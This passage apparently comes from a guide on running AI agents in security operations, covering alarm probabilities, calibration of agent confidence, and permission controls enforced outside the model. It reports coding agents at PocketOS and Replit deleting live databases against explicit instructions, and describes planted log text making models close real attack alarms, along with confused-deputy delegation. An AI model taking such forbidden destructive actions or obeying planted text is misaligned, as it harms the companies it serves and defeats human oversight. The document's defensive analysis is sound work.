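All of this needs a value for p, and people tend to guess too high. Suppose an alarm fires on 99% of attacked machines and only 1% of clean ones, and that one machine in 1,000 is under attack. Among the company's 2,000 workstations, two are under attack and both probably set off the alarm. So do about 20 of the 1,998 clean ones. Only two of the 22 alarms are real:

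p = (0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9%

Neglecting how rare attacks are is an example of the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) shows how badly this affects security alarms. In the paper's example, two in every 100,000 events logged on a small network belong to intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one in 100,000 harmless events, two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it raises a false alarm on one in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Missing some intrusions reduces this share far less. At the lower false-alarm rate, 58% of alarms are real even if the detector catches only 70% of intrusions.

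At a 9% probability of attack, the agent should isolate the workstation and ask about the file server. More evidence could change the decision about the file server. Suppose the program is also running under a privileged account, one with wide access, and that this is true of 43% of attacks but only 10% of harmless programs, making it 4.3 times as likely in an attack. This evidence is easiest to combine with the alarm using odds, which are the probability of attack divided by the probability of no attack. The odds start at 1 to 999. The alarm multiplies them by 99, giving roughly 1 to 10, and the privileged account multiplies them by 4.3, giving 0.43 to 1, or a probability of 30%.

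Odds also show how much evidence each action needs. If one machine in 1,000 is attacked, the agent should isolate the workstation without asking once the evidence is about 35 times as likely under attack as otherwise. For the file server, the evidence must be about 1,100 times as likely. The alarm and the privileged account together give a factor of about 426, which is more than enough for the workstation, but the file server would need evidence 2.6 times as strong.

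The starting figure can change quickly. If the company confirmed ransomware on a neighbouring machine an hour ago, perhaps one machine in 20 is now under attack, and the same alarm alone means an 84% chance of attack. That would justify isolating the file server without waiting for an answer. In quiet times the company can check the calculation by counting how many past alarms of this type were real. It can use an agent's stated confidence as p only if it has measured how often the agent is right at that level of confidence.

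*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) shows that combining weak signs of an attack can greatly reduce false alarms. In a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure, rules that judged each event alone caught 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. A method that added up weak signs around each person, device and service caught 63% of attacks and raised 11 false alarms a day. The simulation has unusually complete logs, so a real company should expect weaker results.

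An agent can often find more evidence itself through read-only calls. At 02:10 it could look for the program in the maintenance calendar, or check whether other workstations are running it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) derives the optimal policy for an agent that can either search for a missing piece of information or ask a busy person. The agent should search until a certain number of searches have failed, and then ask. In one worked example, it asks at once when the penalty for asking is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches when the penalty is 8, and after six when it is 60. The agent also keeps searching for a while after asking. For the file server, delay would do far more harm than a question, so the agent should probably wake someone first and search while it waits.

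### Why a wipe can nearly always wait

The simple threshold works badly for wiping. Suppose that wiping a clean workstation costs 8,000 in lost files and rebuilding, and that never wiping an infected one costs 40,000, because somebody eventually reconnects it. The threshold is then 8,000/48,000, or about 17%, so by this rule the agent should wipe a workstation that has a 30% chance of being infected.

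The calculation ignores that the company will know more by morning. It can leave the workstation isolated, let a responder find out what happened, and wipe only if the attack was real. If this costs 200 and the responder always gets the answer right, the expected costs at a 30% chance of a real attack are 12,000 for never wiping, 5,600 for wiping now and 200 for waiting. Wiping now beats waiting only when (1 − p) × 8,000 is less than 200, which requires p to be above 97.5%. If the responder can settle only half of such cases, the threshold is 95%. Both thresholds ignore the evidence that an early wipe destroys when the attack is real. If that evidence is worth at least 200, wiping now is never cheaper than waiting for a responder who always gets the answer right.

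The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied choices such as whether to build on a wild valley before anyone knows what it will be worth. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. A planner who builds now can't undo it, but one who waits can learn the land's value and then choose the better use. The expected benefit of choosing later, calculated beforehand, is E[max(build, preserve)]. Fixing that later choice now, using only averages, gives max(E[build], E[preserve]), which can never be larger. The difference is the value of keeping the option open, and it doesn't depend on the planner being risk-averse.

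Wiping the workstation is irreversible, like building on the valley. Isolating it first gives up very little because isolation can be reversed, and it also lowers the expected cost of waiting. If the workstation stayed on the network overnight, a 30% chance of losing 40,000 would mean an expected loss of 12,000, more than the 5,600 cost of wiping it at once.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the matching rule for business investment, which is that a firm should commit only when the cost of delay exceeds the expected value of what waiting would reveal. Fisher stresses that postponing has value only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime, so delaying an irreversible action on an isolated machine over a weekend gains nothing if nobody investigates it. Waiting can also allow harm. A thief can read a stolen laptop's unencrypted disk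 whether or not the laptop is on the company's network, so a remote wipe may be the only defence.

The argument for waiting is weaker for the file server. The OECD notes in its discussion of cost-benefit analysis that a policy's benefits and costs may both be irreversible. If the server holds the only copy of yesterday's work, ransomware could permanently destroy it while the company gathers information. The company could then suffer irreversible losses whether it acts or waits, so it has to compare their sizes using w and D.

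### Where the numbers can mislead

Every cost in the running case is a guess, and a real company's would be too. Lee and colleagues warned that trying to quantify everything usually produces misleading results, and recommended comparing relative sizes. One way to do this is to ask how wrong a guess would have to be to change the decision. At 30%, isolating the workstation stays cheaper than doing nothing unless a wrongful isolation costs more than about 17,000, over 40 times the estimate, so that estimate doesn't need refining. The file server decision is more sensitive to errors in the estimates. If a wrongful isolation costs less than about 15,600, rather than the estimated 40,000, the agent should isolate the server without asking. The same is true if the damage during the wait exceeds about 60,000, which is possible if the approver takes an hour to answer.

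The base rate is also a guess, and Axelsson admitted that the paper's own probabilities were subjective. If one machine in 10,000 is under attack instead of one in 1,000, p is only about 1% based on the alarm alone, and the agent should ask about the workstation instead of isolating it.

An average can obscure a small chance of a disastrous loss. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that wrongly isolating the file server costs the company 5 million. That adds only 5,000 to C and raises the simple threshold from 17% to 18%, although the loss might bankrupt the company. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds a separate cap, which rules out any action whose chance of causing an unacceptable loss is too high, even if its average outcome is good. If the company tolerates at most a one-in-10,000 chance of losing more than 1 million, the agent may isolate the server by itself only when p is at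 least 90%.

The paper applies its cap on the chance of disaster only where doing nothing is acceptable, which it may not be during a ransomware attack. Suppose a real attack has a 1% chance of costing 5 million. If there is a 30% chance that the attack is real, the chance of disaster is 3 in 1,000 for doing nothing and 0.7 in 1,000 for isolating. A cap that applies only to the agent's actions would push the company towards the riskier option. It is better to work out the chance of disaster for every option, including doing nothing and asking, and to choose the option with the lowest chance if they all exceed the cap.

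Multiplying the odds by 99 and then by 4.3 assumes that the two signs are independent, and they may not be. Administrators often run large maintenance jobs under privileged accounts, and these jobs are the harmless programs most likely to set off an alarm about mass file changes. If 35% of the harmless programs that trigger the alarm use such an account, the second sign is only about 1.2 times likelier under attack, and p rises from 9% to 11% instead of 30%. The right choices at 02:10 stay the same in this case. With five or six overlapping signs, though, an agent that treats them as independent could calculate that an attack is nearly certain from what is really one observation. The company should therefore measure how often signs occur together in harmless cases, or count signs with a common cause only once.

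The thresholds also apply to one action at a time, but an agent can repeat the same mistake hundreds of times. *BlueSTAR* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, read raw security logs during an attack on a test network and proposed containment actions that nobody carried out. Of its 469 proposals, 18 (3.8%) were correct, just above the 3.4% threshold at which the agent in the running case may isolate a workstation without asking. But 313 of the proposals were to isolate the defenders' own machine, where a wrongful isolation would cost far more than 400. When software filtered the logs first, all four of the model's proposals were correct, though four is too few to say much about its error rate.

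Mistakes can also build on one another, as when an agent isolates a server and then mistakes its silence for a sign of attack. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this effect in a simple model of how many of an agent's actions people should review. If errors don't spread, the cheapest policy is to review nothing whenever the expected harm of an unreviewed action is less than the cost of reviewing it. If errors do spread, the cheapest policy in the model is to review 92% of actions even when that harm is only 0.8 of the review cost. The figures are illustrative, but a similar correction applies to containment. The figure of 400 for a wrongly isolated workstation holds for the first one of the night. By the fiftieth, the agent is probably reacting to something harmless that many machines share, and the company should make it stop and ask.

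## Checking whether the agent's confidence can be relied on

The thresholds for the 02:10 case depend on the probability that the attack is real, and an AI agent will readily give one. If the agent says 90%, the company needs to know how often it is right when it says that. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. If a well-calibrated agent rates a hundred alarms as 90% likely to be attacks, about ninety of them will be attacks.

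The company should also check what the agent's confidence score refers to. A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of an attack if the verdict is "ransomware", but a 10% chance if the verdict is "harmless", and the two cases look the same in a log that records only the score.

### Measuring calibration from past cases

The company can collect old alarms for which the agent recorded a probability of attack before anyone knew the answer. It groups them by that probability and counts how many were real. Suppose it has 100 such cases:

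| Stated probability of attack | Cases | Real attacks | Share that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| 70% | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| 20% | 30 | 3 | 10% |

This agent is overconfident in every group. Its average stated probability was 65%, but only 36% of the alarms were real.

The Brier score turns such a record into one number:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

N is the number of cases, pᵢ is the stated probability for case i, and yᵢ is 1 if the attack was real and 0 if it wasn't. A perfect score is 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. A real attack that the agent put at 95% adds 0.0025 to the sum, while a false alarm given the same probability adds 0.9025, so confident mistakes raise the score the most. The three groups add 14.5, 11.1 and 3.0, which gives a score of 28.6/100, or 0.286. This is worse than the 0.230 the agent would have scored by saying 36% every time.

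The agent's numbers are still useful, because alarms with higher numbers were more often real. If the company replaces 95%, 70% and 20% with the observed rates of 60%, 30% and 10%, the score improves to 0.186. That score is optimistic because the same cases were used to make the correction and to test it, so the company should check the correction on later cases.

The correction changes what the agent should do about the file server. The agent should isolate the server at once only above 52%, so a stated 70% would trigger isolation, but the corrected 30% means it should wake someone instead. The correction makes no difference to the workstation, because even the lowest corrected figure, 10%, is above the 3.4% needed to isolate it without asking.

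A separate measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen real attack received a higher number than a randomly chosen false alarm, with ties counting as half. The agent in the example scores about 0.75, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The company needs both measures because, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, an agent that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but that confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

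With only 40 alarms on record, 24 of them real attacks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 74%. When the agent states 95%, the company therefore can't tell whether the true probability is above the 52% threshold. Very high thresholds are even harder to check. Wiping at once required a probability above 97.5%, and the company would need about 120 cases in a row without a mistake to show that an agent is that reliable.

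The record can also be biased, because the company never finds out about a missed attack if the agent closes the alarm as harmless and nobody looks again. Someone should therefore investigate a random sample of the alarms the agent closed. Records also go out of date. Canale trained a malware classifier on three months of files and set it to flag 0.1% of harmless ones. Over the next eleven months it still ranked files almost perfectly, but in two months it flagged 0.35% and 0.62% of the harmless ones. The company should start a new record when the model changes, and it will need that record again if it considers giving the agent more authority.

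### How well models judge their own answers

Some models are well calibrated on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been at a particular place. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103 (lower is better), and a human volunteer scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among four answers and stating 25% confidence each time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367.

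Agents' confidence is much less reliable on long tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had agents attempt 100 programming tasks and then asked the same models to review the results. On average, GPT-5.2 Codex gave its solutions a 73% chance of being correct, but 35% were correct. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. *Blind Spots* (2026), which asked for estimates before agents began command-line tasks, found every model overconfident, by 13 to 41 percentage points.

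More capable models can still be overconfident. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open mathematical conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It settled nine of the 87 that remained after checks, which is impressive, but its average estimate had been 62%. Its Brier score was 0.351 (lower is better). Its estimates were more useful for ranking the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures that it had rated at 75% or more, compared with 5 of the other 70. A security team could use confidence estimates like these to decide which alarm to read first, but not whether to isolate a server.

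A good record on one kind of task may not carry over to another. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) found that on a chart-reading test, GPT-5.6 Sol stated 98% confidence on average and was right 97% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was just as confident but right only 84% of the time. Sánchez also had six models answer questions from a folder of financial documents. When irrelevant documents surrounded the useful ones, every model's accuracy fell, to between 68% and 81%, and Sánchez reports that stated confidence was the same for right and wrong answers. An agent investigating an alarm has a similar job, because it must find a few relevant log entries among millions.

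It also matters when the agent is asked for its confidence. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, asked five models for their confidence at every step of long web searches. Confidence at the last step separated successes from failures fairly well, with a mean AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, the AUROC was no higher than 0.60, probably because the agents often abandoned one line of search for another. The company therefore learns little from a number the 02:10 agent gives while it is still investigating. Until the agent finishes, the company can rely on how often past alarms of that type were real.

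Several methods can improve confidence estimates, but each has limits. Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing models to look for bugs, which reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. For GPT-5.2 Codex, a standard statistical correction worked better, cutting the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 42 points to 1. But the model's AUROC was only 0.58, and the correction doesn't improve how solutions are ranked, so the corrected numbers barely separate good solutions from bad ones. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, calculated confidence with a simple separate model that uses the agent's whole run, and this beat the usual methods on eight benchmarks. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded small agents for confidence that matched the outcome. The agents got better at predicting which tasks they would fail, but not at predicting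 which attempts at the same task would fail.

### Canale's test of a model that closes alarms

None of those studies involved containing an attack. Canale's simulated company, where adding up weak signs reduced false alarms, comes much closer. It has 200 people, 343 devices and 35 kinds of log that record about 415,000 events a day. The simulation includes 26 types of attack and plenty of harmless activity that resembles them, such as engineers using emergency access during an outage. Because the attacks were simulated, Canale could tell which events belonged to them and mark every verdict as right or wrong.

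One two-day run contained 73 scored attacks. The detection software caught 39 of them and raised about 33 false alarms a day. A language model then read each alarm, up to 25 of the events behind it, and background such as a person's role and usual working hours. It gave a verdict, a confidence score and a list of the events it relied on. If it called an alarm harmless with a confidence of at least 0.7, the software closed the alarm.

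This removed about 90% of the false alarms, leaving 2.7 a day with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.3 with Gemini 4. But Flash-Lite also closed every alarm for 17 of the 39 detected attacks (44%), and Gemini 4 did so for 12 (31%), so no analyst would have seen those attacks.

The models' stated confidence gave little protection. Its Brier score was 0.25 for Flash-Lite, no better than saying 50% every time, and 0.18 for Gemini 4. Canale then required a confidence of at least 0.9 and barred the model from closing any alarm that the detection software had given a high risk score. These two rules recovered 6 of the 17 attacks that Flash-Lite had hidden and added 4.6 false alarms a day. Some smaller models that Canale trained stated 0.9 on every answer, so the confidence requirement filtered out none of their answers.

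In Canale's complete system, fixed rules first determined what the model could close. Rare, severe signals and alarms with a risk score of at least 0.9 went straight to analysts. The model could close the rest only at a confidence of 0.9 or more. Over three two-day simulations, the system detected 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's output, and Gemini 4's closures hid none of the other 25. False alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new simulations, however, the model's closures hid four attacks.

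The rules explain only part of the result. The complete system also had better detection, which followed links between people, machines and services and often raised several alarms for one attack. Gemini 4 still closed 109 alarms that contained attack events, but each of those attacks had another alarm open. In one simulation, 37% of all attacks reached analysts when Gemini 4 reviewed alarms from the simpler detection system, compared with 67% with the better one, at the same number of false alarms. Without the limits on what the model could close, the complete system would have missed about four more attacks across the first three simulations.

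The rules also can't catch an attack that the detection software misses. The system caught 113 of 128 attacks of the types Canale had used to tune the detection rules, but only 14 of 81 attacks of other types.

### What happened when the model could contain attacks

Canale also fed the model's verdicts on the 73 attacks into a simulated response. When a person reviewed every alarm, the company contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes, and staff did 76 reviews a day. Under automatic containment, the software isolated the target whenever the model classified an alarm as malicious with at least 0.8 confidence. It closed alarms classified as harmless and sent the rest to a person. The company then contained only 17 attacks, but in a median of 8.9 minutes and with 6 reviews a day. The software took 16 containment actions a day, 2 of them wrongful.

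Automatic containment stopped fewer attacks partly because the same model could also close alarms. A company could separate these powers by letting the agent isolate a workstation when it is confident of an attack, while people still review the alarms it proposes to close. This would keep the quick response without letting the model close alarms about real attacks unreviewed, but it would need many more than 6 reviews a day, and Canale didn't test it.

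When Canale raised the required confidence to 0.95, the software took 14 actions a day, of which 1.3 were wrongful. That is about 9%, while a well-calibrated model would be wrong at most 5% of the time at that level. This suggests overconfidence, but the counts are very small. If the daily rates come from the day and a half that Canale scored, about 2 of 21 actions were wrongful. A model with a 5% error rate would make at least two mistakes in 21 actions about 28% of the time.

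An error rate of 9% would be acceptable for isolating workstations and, on the earlier estimates, even for the file server. A real company should expect a much higher rate, because attacks are much rarer there than in the simulation, which has about 49 a day among 200 people. If attacks were a hundred times rarer and harmless look-alikes just as common, roughly nine in ten containments would be wrongful. That rate would still be acceptable for isolating a workstation but far too high for the file server. The company therefore has to measure calibration on its own alarms.

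### What should count as evidence

An agent's stated confidence only summarizes what it found, so the company should judge the findings themselves. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was 95% confident that seven logins to one mail account within three minutes were an attack. A second agent, which saw the recorded evidence but not the first one's reasoning, noted that no login had failed or come from outside the company. A mail program reconnecting would look the same. A third agent, acting as judge, weighed the records instead of the stated confidence and correctly closed the alarm.

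Tsegai and colleagues tested this arrangement on 1,247 alarms from replayed logs, using GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. The judge overturned the first agent's conclusion 31 times, correctly each time, but all 31 alarms were false, so it never caught an attack the first agent had missed. Asking a model to review its own work went badly. One common method corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones.

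Their study also shows the danger of treating an empty search as proof that nothing is wrong. They tested five standard ways of organising an agent, and each missed at least 40% of the attack alarms. One dismissed 99% of attack alarms when its searches found nothing, compared with 30% when at least one search returned something. Their own system closes an alarm only if it has positive evidence of a harmless cause or has searched thoroughly enough. It missed 3% of attack alarms and sent 18% of all alarms to analysts, about the same as the share that were attacks. If the agent at 02:10 searches other workstations for the program and finds nothing, the attacker may have given it another name there.

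Independent evidence has to come from separate records. A second model reading the same log adds little, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The more accurate models had more errors in common. Taking a majority vote among models doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84% of the time, while the best single model was right 91%.

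Who could have written a record also matters, because text planted in logs can mislead an agent even when it has been told to distrust such text. In Canale's tests, planted text made Gemini 4 close four of 24 attack cases that it had otherwise kept open. Planted text hid none of the seven attacks that Canale tried against the complete system, because each attack also triggered another alarm that the attacker couldn't influence. An attacker may want defenders either to miss an attack or to overreact, so text that an attacker could have written should never be enough to close an alarm or isolate a critical asset.

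Finally, the agent should link each claim to a record that a person can open. Sánchez calls these links "receipts" and argues that they let the person approving an answer check it first. Software can confirm that the record exists, but somebody still has to read it. In Canale's triage tests, the Gemini models never cited an event that was missing from the evidence, but still closed real attacks.

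The table applies these rules to the 02:10 case. It assumes the attacker controls the workstation and the backup account but not the central log system, which keeps its own copies.

| What the agent reports | Could the attacker have written it? | How the company should count it |
|---|---|---|
| "I am 95% confident" | Possibly, by misleading the agent | Not as evidence |
| The program's name and description suggest maintenance | Yes | Not as a reason to close the alarm |
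| The central log shows files on the server changing one after another | The attacker can cause the changes but can't edit the log | As one source for the fact that files are changing |
| The workstation's security software reports the same changes | Possibly | As the same event, not a second sign of attack |
| The login server shows the backup account in use from a workstation that it has never used before | The attacker can cause the login but can't edit the log | As a separate sign of attack |
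| The maintenance calendar has no entry for tonight | Possibly, by deleting one | As weak evidence, since people forget to add entries |
| A second model agrees | Possibly, by misleading both models | As no new evidence unless it found another record |

The alarm alone is enough for the workstation. For the file server, the company could require two separate signs of attack, at least one of them from a log the attacker can't edit. The changing files and the unusual login would meet that rule, as long as harmless jobs rarely produce both.

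## Enforcing the limits outside the model

The company has now set a class for each action, a probability at which to act and a rule for what counts as evidence. A permission can stop a forbidden tool call because the program that receives the call checks the permission, however the model understood its instructions. If the company only wrote its rules into the agent's prompt, the instructions that the model reads before it starts work, the model would probably comply most of the time, but nothing would block a forbidden call when it didn't. The model reads the prompt as text, along with log entries and file names that an attacker may have written to influence it.

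In April 2026, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, a software company. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent had been doing a routine task in a test environment, but its access token also worked on the live system. The hosting provider also let a single call delete the data and its backups without confirmation, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. If the token had covered only the test environment, the same call would have failed.

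Nine months earlier, an agent from the software company Replit wiped a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system (Fortune, 2025). It had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The two incidents show that an instruction is a poor safeguard against an action nobody can undo, though they can't show how often agents ignore instructions. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a 2025 paper on agents' permissions, recommends letting people give instructions in ordinary language while the system enforces fixed limits, so that the agent stays within them even if it misreads the request.

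### Identities, credentials and allow lists

The agent needs a separate identity for each workflow. If one identity investigates alarms, isolates machines and cleans up old firewall rules, it always holds the permissions for all three jobs. Text planted in an alarm could then lead the agent to delete a firewall rule. With separate identities, the agent has only the permissions for its current job, as long as it can't choose which identity to use.

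Separate identities also help analysts see who did what. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) recounts a case from Enriquez's *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (2026), in which an employee typed a password into a phishing site. Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts didn't realise Defender had taken these actions, mistook them for a spreading attack, and called in the security leadership.

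Each identity needs a credential, such as a secret key or token. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can steal credentials that never change or that several agents share, and then act under a trusted name. A token that works for 15 minutes and only for one incident is much less useful to a thief. It is safer still if the agent never holds the credential, because planted text then can't make the agent reveal it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a separate program, the custodian, that keeps the credentials, checks that the agent has permission, and performs the operation.

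The company must also be able to withdraw a permission while the agent is working. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a withdrawal should interrupt running agents, and warns that helper agents may carry on after someone stops the agent that started them. No standard for any of this is settled yet. NIST's draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026), and NIST was still discussing next steps in November.

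An allow list names the tools an agent may call and the targets it may use them on. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) gave its defending agents two prepared commands on a test network, one to power off a machine and one to block traffic between a machine and other parts of the network. The agents could choose only which machine to act on. Such an agent can't wipe a disk, whatever it reads, but it could still power off a login server and lose the contents of the server's memory. The list should therefore restrict targets as well as tools, for example by letting the agent isolate only ordinary workstations.

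### What the policy engine decides

Unlike an allow list, the policy engine also checks the current state of the company's systems, so it can take account of circumstances such as how many machines the agent has already isolated tonight. The order of its rules matters because a broad permission that someone adds later could override an absolute prohibition. *Agentao* (2026), a system for running agents, prevents this by checking absolute prohibitions before anything else.

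The engine should also check where the details of a call came from. *AgentCap* (2026) requires an agent to declare the purpose of each call but treats the declaration as untrusted, because the model wrote it. Its policies can also refuse a value that appears only in untrusted text but accept it if it also appears in a trusted source. For containment, the name of the machine to isolate should come from the security software's alert, not from the free text of a log entry. Otherwise an attacker could get the file server isolated by writing its name into a log.

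A second AI model is a poor substitute for fixed rules, since the same planted text may mislead it too. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) found that several supposedly deterministic designs still use a model to write or apply their rules. In *Sapien* (2026), for example, before the agent starts each task, a model writes a policy based on the user's request, which ordinary software then enforces. This is reasonable when a trusted person typed the request. But a SOC agent's work usually starts with an alarm, which may contain an attacker's text, so people should write and review the agent's rules in advance.

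*Sapien* also returns blocked calls to the agent so that it can try something else, which means fewer questions for the user. This works when the agent has asked for the wrong file, but a person needs to know if the engine blocks a call to isolate a server that may be under attack.

### Why delegation must not add authority

Suppose the SOC agent can't wipe anything, but the company's IT support agent can, because it rebuilds broken laptops. At 02:10 the SOC agent asks it to "rebuild" the workstation. The support agent has the permission and sees a request from inside the company, so it erases the disk.

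Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its authority on behalf of a caller that lacks that authority. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* considers language models especially prone to this because their training generally doesn't teach them to question the authority of whoever sends a prompt.

The remedy is to limit a delegated request to the permissions that every agent in the chain holds. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines this limit as the intersection of the agents' permissions. An agent can pass on less authority than it has, but not more. For example, if the SOC agent may read logs and isolate workstations, and the support agent may read logs and wipe workstations, the support agent may only read logs when acting for the SOC agent.

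Software has to enforce the limits on delegated permissions at every step. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that a record of who delegated to whom doesn't by itself reduce what the last agent can do. Without enforcement, the permission an agent uses to call a tool may be broader or last longer than the one originally granted, which *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls "authority drift". In *AgentCap*, a gateway accepts a second agent's call only after tracing that call's permission back to the token the policy engine issued.

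Permissions that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous together. In an example from *Bounded Agents*, a token lets an agent read documents and send email but doesn't stop it from emailing confidential documents to an outsider. Preventing that requires checking what the agent has already done.

### How Agent-Lock checks a proposal

Addington, in *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, combines most of these ideas in Agent-Lock, a policy engine for SOC agents presented at a workshop in February 2026. It treats the agent as an untrusted source of proposals and handles each one in five steps:

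1. Before the model reads a log entry, Agent-Lock removes or neutralises text that looks like an instruction, and labels each field with its source.
2. The model submits its proposal as a structured record. In Addington's example, the record names the action (isolate a host), the target, the reason (contact with an attacker's server), a risk level and an undo step. It also cites a numbered log entry as evidence, with a confidence of 0.95. If the record doesn't fit the required format, the agent gets an error.
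3. Ordinary code compares the proposal with the company's records. These include an asset register that ranks machines from Tier-0, the critical assets, down to Tier-3, a register of accounts, the approved maintenance windows and the change tickets. If an administrator had booked a maintenance job for 02:10, this is where the engine could find it.
4. The engine considers the proposal together with the agent's recent actions.
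5. It allows, blocks or escalates the proposal and logs the decision.

The fourth step relies heavily on quotas. Agent-Lock limits how many disruptive actions the agent may take against a given machine or account in a set period, and escalates after more than three medium-risk actions within a minute. CSO Online reported that in Enriquez's test, simulated attacks led Defender to disable all 18 accounts in a small test network, including the administrator's. A quota of three accounts an hour across the whole network would have left 15 working. The engine should set the risk level itself, because an agent could avoid a quota based on risk by labelling every action "low".

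A second rule protects the systems that defenders need in order to respond. Agent-Lock blocks any sequence of actions that it predicts would cut the security team off from its monitoring or login systems. In the *BlueSTAR* test, the agent proposed isolating the defenders' own machine 313 times. A rule like this could have blocked the first attempt, while a quota alone would have let some attempts through.

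Agent-Lock also keeps a trust score from 0 to 1 for each source of evidence, and requires a high score before the agent may disrupt anything important. After each action, it updates the score τ:

new τ = (1 − η)τ + ηg

Here g is 1 if the evidence and the action turned out well and 0 otherwise, and η sets how quickly the score changes. Suppose η is 0.2, the required score is 0.7 and a log source starts at 0.9. One bad outcome lowers its score to 0.72 and a second to 0.58, so the agent can no longer rely on that source.

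Two good outcomes would bring the score back to 0.73, so an attacker who controls the source could regain trust by sending a few accurate reports. Recovery can also be too hard for an honest source, because in the published procedure scores change only after actions that the engine allowed. A source below the required score can therefore recover only through actions that need less trust. Someone should review the scores instead of leaving them entirely to the formula.

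### One rule and the four proposals

Addington's main rule is short:

BLOCK if the action is "isolate" or "shut down" AND the target is Tier-0

None of the four proposals at 02:10 would trigger the rule. The workstation and the file server aren't Tier-0, and the rule doesn't cover disabling accounts or wiping disks. A broader version in the paper covers disabling accounts but not wiping disks. Addington describes Agent-Lock as denying by default, but the sample code returns "allow" whenever the rule doesn't match. The sample rules would therefore allow a wipe unless the format check rejects "wipe" as an unknown action.

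The company can avoid this by listing what it permits and blocking everything else:

- ALLOW if the action is "isolate", the asset register lists the target as an ordinary workstation, the probability of attack is at least 3.4%, the agent has isolated fewer than five machines in the past hour, and monitoring and login systems would stay reachable.
- Otherwise, ESCALATE if the action is "isolate" or "disable account" and the probability is high enough to justify waking someone.
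- Otherwise, BLOCK.

The engine takes the probability from the company's record of past alarms of the same type, not from the agent. For the 02:10 alarm, the probability is about 9%.

| Proposed action | Addington's sample rule | The company's rule | Reason for the company's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the workstation | Allow | Allow | It meets all five conditions |
| Disable the backup account | Allow | Escalate | The agent may disable accounts only with approval |
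| Isolate the file server | Allow | Escalate | The target isn't a workstation, and 9% is above the 4.5% at which asking is worthwhile |
| Wipe the workstation | Allow, if the format check accepts it | Block | Wiping isn't on the list |

The earlier cost estimates would justify letting the agent isolate the file server without asking if the probability were above 52%. The rule omits this permission because the company doesn't yet have enough past cases to trust a figure that high.

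The company should also give the agent a credential that doesn't permit wiping disks, so that a mistake in the rules isn't enough to erase one. Policy engines and credential stores are software and can have flaws too. In the OpenAI test that the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed, the models got past their restrictions through a flaw in other software.

### What the test of Agent-Lock showed

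Addington tested Agent-Lock with an agent based on GPT-4, now an old model, and ran each of 50 synthetic cases five times. The cases came from a public set of network attack data and looked like ordinary SOC records. Twenty were real threats, 15 were unusual but harmless, and 15 were traps. Ten of the traps contained planted instructions, and five contained false evidence against the company's own systems.

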